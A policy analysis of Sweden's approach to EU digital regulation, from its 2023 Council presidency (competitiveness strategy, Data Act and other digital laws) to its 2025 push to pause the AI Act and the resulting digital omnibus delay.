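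## Sweden's preference for innovation and lighter rules in EU digital law

Sweden left no visible position on foundation models from its presidency, but it openly stated what it wanted from EU business regulation in general. In its presidency programme, Sweden promised to work for "long-term and predictable rules" that would promote competition and "reduce the regulatory burden", so that the EU could lead on digital innovation. It also wanted the Commission, the Council and the Parliament to carry out thorough impact assessments, which estimate a law's costs and effects in advance. Including the Council and the Parliament was pointed, because they can add expensive duties after the Commission has assessed its own proposal, as the Parliament did with foundation models.

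The government's main concern on data was openness. It called data "a strategic resource" but added that the EU "must not cut itself off from the rest of the world". It also argued that the EU had to stay open to become a leader in technology more generally.

The Swedish government wanted EU digital rules to be both predictable and light, and during its presidency it did not have to choose between the two. The goals differ because a company can plan more easily around a strict but stable rule than around a mild one that the EU keeps rewriting.

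### The competitiveness strategy

Sweden's most visible success in this area was a long-term competitiveness strategy rather than a law. Ebba Busch, the minister for energy, business and industry, told the Riksdag's EU committee on 17 May 2023 that EU leaders had asked the Commission for the strategy largely on Swedish initiative. According to the Riksdag's record of the meeting, *Konkurrenskraftsfrågor* (2023), she added that the previous government had already made competitiveness a priority for the presidency. Sweden's interest in the issue therefore predates Kristersson's right-wing coalition.

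The Commission published the strategy on 16 March. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)168* (2023) sets out nine drivers of growth, from the single market to trade, and 17 indicators for measuring progress. Two of the indicators concern companies' use of digital technology:

- By 2030, more than 90 per cent of small and medium-sized companies should reach a basic digital level, which means using at least four of twelve listed technologies. In 2022, 69 per cent did.
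- At least 75 per cent of companies should use cloud computing, big data or AI. Only about 8 per cent used AI in 2021.

The Commission promised to propose ways to cut companies' reporting burdens by 25 per cent "without undermining the related policy objectives", with the first proposals, including some on digital rules, due before the autumn. It would also check how each new proposal affected competitiveness, make more use of regulatory sandboxes and consider giving laws in fast-moving fields an expiry or review date.

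The Dutch ministers Adriaansens and Van Huffelen wrote in May that the strategy was mostly a list of existing policies and lacked a thorough analysis of why companies struggled in Europe. They welcomed the plans to reduce burdens but doubted some of the indicators, which a few other governments also found too vague.

Their criticism fits the digital part well, since the two targets above came from an EU programme adopted in December 2022. Sweden mainly added a procedure for ministers to review the indicators every year and report to the EU leaders' spring summit. Daniel Blockert, a Swedish ambassador who accompanied Busch, said an annual review of the single market already existed but had not worked very well.

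Leaders spent little time on the subject at their summit at the end of June. Jessika Roswall, the EU affairs minister, told the committee on 4 July that the economic discussion had been short and had centred on economic security, according to Riksdagen. Jan Ericson, from Kristersson's party, passed on a worry that the goals would not be acted on. Roswall replied that the yearly follow-up would prevent this and that the next presidencies supported it.

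### What happened to five digital laws

Sweden asked for fewer regulatory burdens while chairing negotiations on many new digital laws. The table shows how far five of them advanced in six months.

| Law | Purpose | 1 January 2023 | 30 June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Act | Gives users access to data from connected products and makes it easier to change cloud provider | Governments still negotiating the Council's position | Provisional deal with the Parliament on the whole law (27 June) |
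| Digital identity rules (eIDAS) | Creates a European digital identity wallet | Council position agreed; Parliament's pending | Provisional deal on the core elements only (29 June) |
| Chips Act | Supports semiconductor production and secures supply | Council position agreed; Parliament's pending | Provisional deal on the whole law (18 April); formal adoption pending |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Sets security requirements for digital products | Governments examining the Commission's proposal | Governments still negotiating the Council's position |
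| AI Act | Regulates AI according to risk | Council position agreed; Parliament's pending | Negotiations open, no dispute settled |

The Swedish Government's report to the Riksdag listed the Data Act and the digital identity rules together as an "agreement with the European Parliament". This was accurate, but the Data Act agreement was more complete. Negotiators had settled its political content, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in November. On digital identity, they had settled only the main points. Spain deserves part of the credit for that agreement because it concluded the remaining talks on 8 November, the day before the Swedish Government submitted its report.

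The presidency's results do not include the Cyber Resilience Act. The Swedish government had promised only to advance the Council's work on it as far as possible, and ministers received a progress report on 2 June. Member states still disagreed on issues such as whether manufacturers should report security flaws to national authorities or to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Negotiators lightened that proposal in one respect during Sweden's presidency. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen reported that the compromise text made clearer when the law would apply to open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. The Dutch government wanted to spare developers who offer such software non-commercially, and credited its own efforts for the change. The clarification fits Sweden's preference for lighter rules, but Sweden's role was to chair the talks.

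Sweden concluded negotiations on the Chips Act, which relies heavily on public support for industry, although the government's programme favoured free competition and private investment.

### The Data Act as a test

A tractor's manufacturer would normally control the records its sensors keep of wear and fuel use. The Data Act lets the farmer who owns the tractor obtain those records and have them sent to an independent repair shop. This creates opportunities for repairers, but manufacturers have to design their products and contracts to allow it.

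Sweden took over unfinished negotiations among the governments. On 24 March, ambassadors unanimously approved a mandate, and trilogues followed. Adriaansens and Van Huffelen supported the mandate but wanted two further changes, preferring the Parliament's text on both.

They first wanted to limit what public authorities could demand. Both texts would let an authority obtain data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". The Council's text defined this need more broadly and also covered personal data, which the Parliament's text excluded.

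The Parliament also wanted to exempt fewer manufacturers than the Council did. It would exempt only micro and small companies from the duties on makers of connected products.

The text Sweden defended was therefore lighter for some manufacturers and heavier for companies from which authorities might demand data. Under the final law, which is a compromise, authorities can demand personal data only in a public emergency. Small manufacturers are exempt, and medium-sized ones get temporary relief, for example in the first year after they put a product on the market.

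The rules for cloud services are also hard to describe as "lighter", because the Council's text barred providers from obstructing customers who wanted to end a contract or move their data elsewhere. But this restriction makes it easier for rivals to win those customers, so a government that wants effective competition can consistently support it.

The Council's text is not a reliable guide to Swedish preferences, because Czechia had chaired earlier negotiations on it, all 27 governments agreed to the result, and a presidency has to defend the Council's mandate whatever its own country thinks. Sweden's clearest contribution was speed. It obtained a mandate in twelve weeks and a deal with the Parliament about three months later, which is good evidence that it chaired effectively but weak evidence that it pushed for deregulation.

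### New laws from a government that wanted fewer burdens

The Swedish Government counted 339 decisions and agreements during its presidency. Many, such as sanctions against Russia, were not about regulating companies, but the digital laws did add duties. The government does not appear to have directly explained how this fits with its preference for lighter rules, though its statements suggest two answers.

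A presidency inherits most of its work and, as the government told the Riksdag, acts in the interest of all member states. This explains why Sweden concluded laws it might not have proposed, but not why the government presented them as achievements under the heading of a more competitive EU.

Slottner argued in Gothenburg that one EU law can replace 27 national ones. The European Commission made the same argument in its strategy. It is a good argument where countries would otherwise write conflicting rules, since a company that sells a hiring tool in ten countries would rather comply with one AI law than ten. The argument is weaker where most countries would have written no rules, because the EU law is then an extra cost.

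The commitments in the strategy were also narrower than the language around them. The 25 per cent target covered only reporting requirements. The Commission's "one in, one out" approach offsets a new law's administrative costs, such as certification and labelling, by cutting others in the same field. It does not offset a manufacturer's cost of redesigning a product to comply with the Data Act. Sweden could therefore conclude the Data Act negotiations and support the 25 per cent target without formally contradicting itself, but companies' total burden could still grow.

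### The call to pause the AI Act

By 2025 Sweden no longer held the Council presidency, and Kristersson could criticise the AI Act openly. In February he told a technology conference in Stockholm that Europe risked becoming "some kind of a museum" if its economy kept falling behind the United States and China. Newsio's *Europe risks becoming a ‘museum’ if it doesn’t innovate in AI* (2025) reports that he wanted the EU to soften its strict limits on AI and deregulate.

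On 23 June he told the Riksdag's EU committee that it was confusing for the AI Act to take effect without common standards, according to the Riksdag's record, *Europeiska rådet* (2025). He warned that Europe would fall further behind and that companies would not release new products there, which would hold back innovation and investment. He promised to raise this with EU leaders later that week.

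Kristersson did not ask for a pause to the AI Act in that opening statement. Two days later, his office confirmed that he would raise the idea at the summit, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025), which described him as the first head of government to call for a pause.

Technical standards matter because the Act states many requirements in general terms. For example, a company with a high-risk system must use data of suitable quality, and a standard specifies what that involves. A company that follows the official standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. Without one, each company has to interpret the requirements itself and hope that the authorities accept its interpretation.

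This is a strong argument for delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, but not for delaying the bans on practices such as social scoring, which companies can follow without a technical standard. For general-purpose models, the main aid to compliance was a code of practice. InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* reports that guidance for those models, expected on 2 May, was also late. The lobby group, CCIA Europe, said that critical parts of the Act were still missing and that the EU needed to pause to get it right or risk stalling innovation.

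The Commission was already open to some delay before Kristersson's call. On 5 June its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said that "we should not rule out postponing some parts" if standards and guidelines were late (IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*). She also stressed that industry needed legal certainty. After Kristersson's call, the Commission told Privacy Daily that it was fully committed to the Act's main goals, and in early July a spokesperson ruled out a pause. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned.

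Others were less comfortable with a delay, though few rejected one outright. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, accepted that companies needed time and had to know what to comply with. But he called the Act a welcome attempt to govern AI and warned of the dangers of pausing it, according to IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025).

In the Riksdag committee, the Social Democrat Matilda Ernkrans attacked the EU's simplification drive as a whole. She said it seemed uncoordinated and could endanger the environment and worker protection. She also argued that it rewarded companies that had fallen behind in the green transition at the expense of Swedish companies that had already invested. A delay to the AI Act could have a similar effect on companies that had prepared early, though she was not speaking about AI.

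### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay after all, as part of the digital omnibus, a package to amend several digital laws at once. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) lists these laws as the EU's data protection regulation, its cookie rules, the AI Act and the Data Act, and puts the promised saving at 5 billion euros by 2029. The Data Act had applied for only two months when the Commission proposed amending it.

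The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk AI rules until standards and other support were ready, which addressed almost exactly the complaint Kristersson had made in June. In *EU pauses rules on high-risk AI* (2025), the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise welcomed the proposal as in line with its own position, but advised companies to keep preparing.

Sweden's support for the delay is likely given Kristersson's earlier statements, but they are weaker evidence of its views on the package's other parts, such as the changes to data protection. Many companies and politicians were asking for simpler rules by then, and the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had made a prominent case for them in his 2024 report on competitiveness, so it would be wrong to credit Sweden with the proposal.

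The AI part is now law. The European Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules will now start in December 2027, according to Економічна правда's *Щось пішло не так*, a Ukrainian report on the deal. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* adds that the amendments simplify smaller organisations' obligations but extend the restrictions on harmful uses, including AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

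It is debatable whether this counts as lighter regulation. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU has gained time without fixing what she sees as excessive demands on high-risk systems. That seems right for larger companies, which will face largely the same duties sixteen months later. The delay does address Kristersson's narrower complaint, provided the standards arrive before the new date. It also makes the rules less predictable, since companies now know that the EU may move a deadline shortly before it falls due. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, found industry complaining that the wider simplification drive was too slow and digital rights groups that it went too far.

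The data part has taken longer. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that they want to protect trade secrets, weaken data protection and open up personal data for training AI. All 27 governments agreed this position jointly, after Sweden's general election in September 2026, so it is not evidence of what Kristersson's government wanted in 2025.
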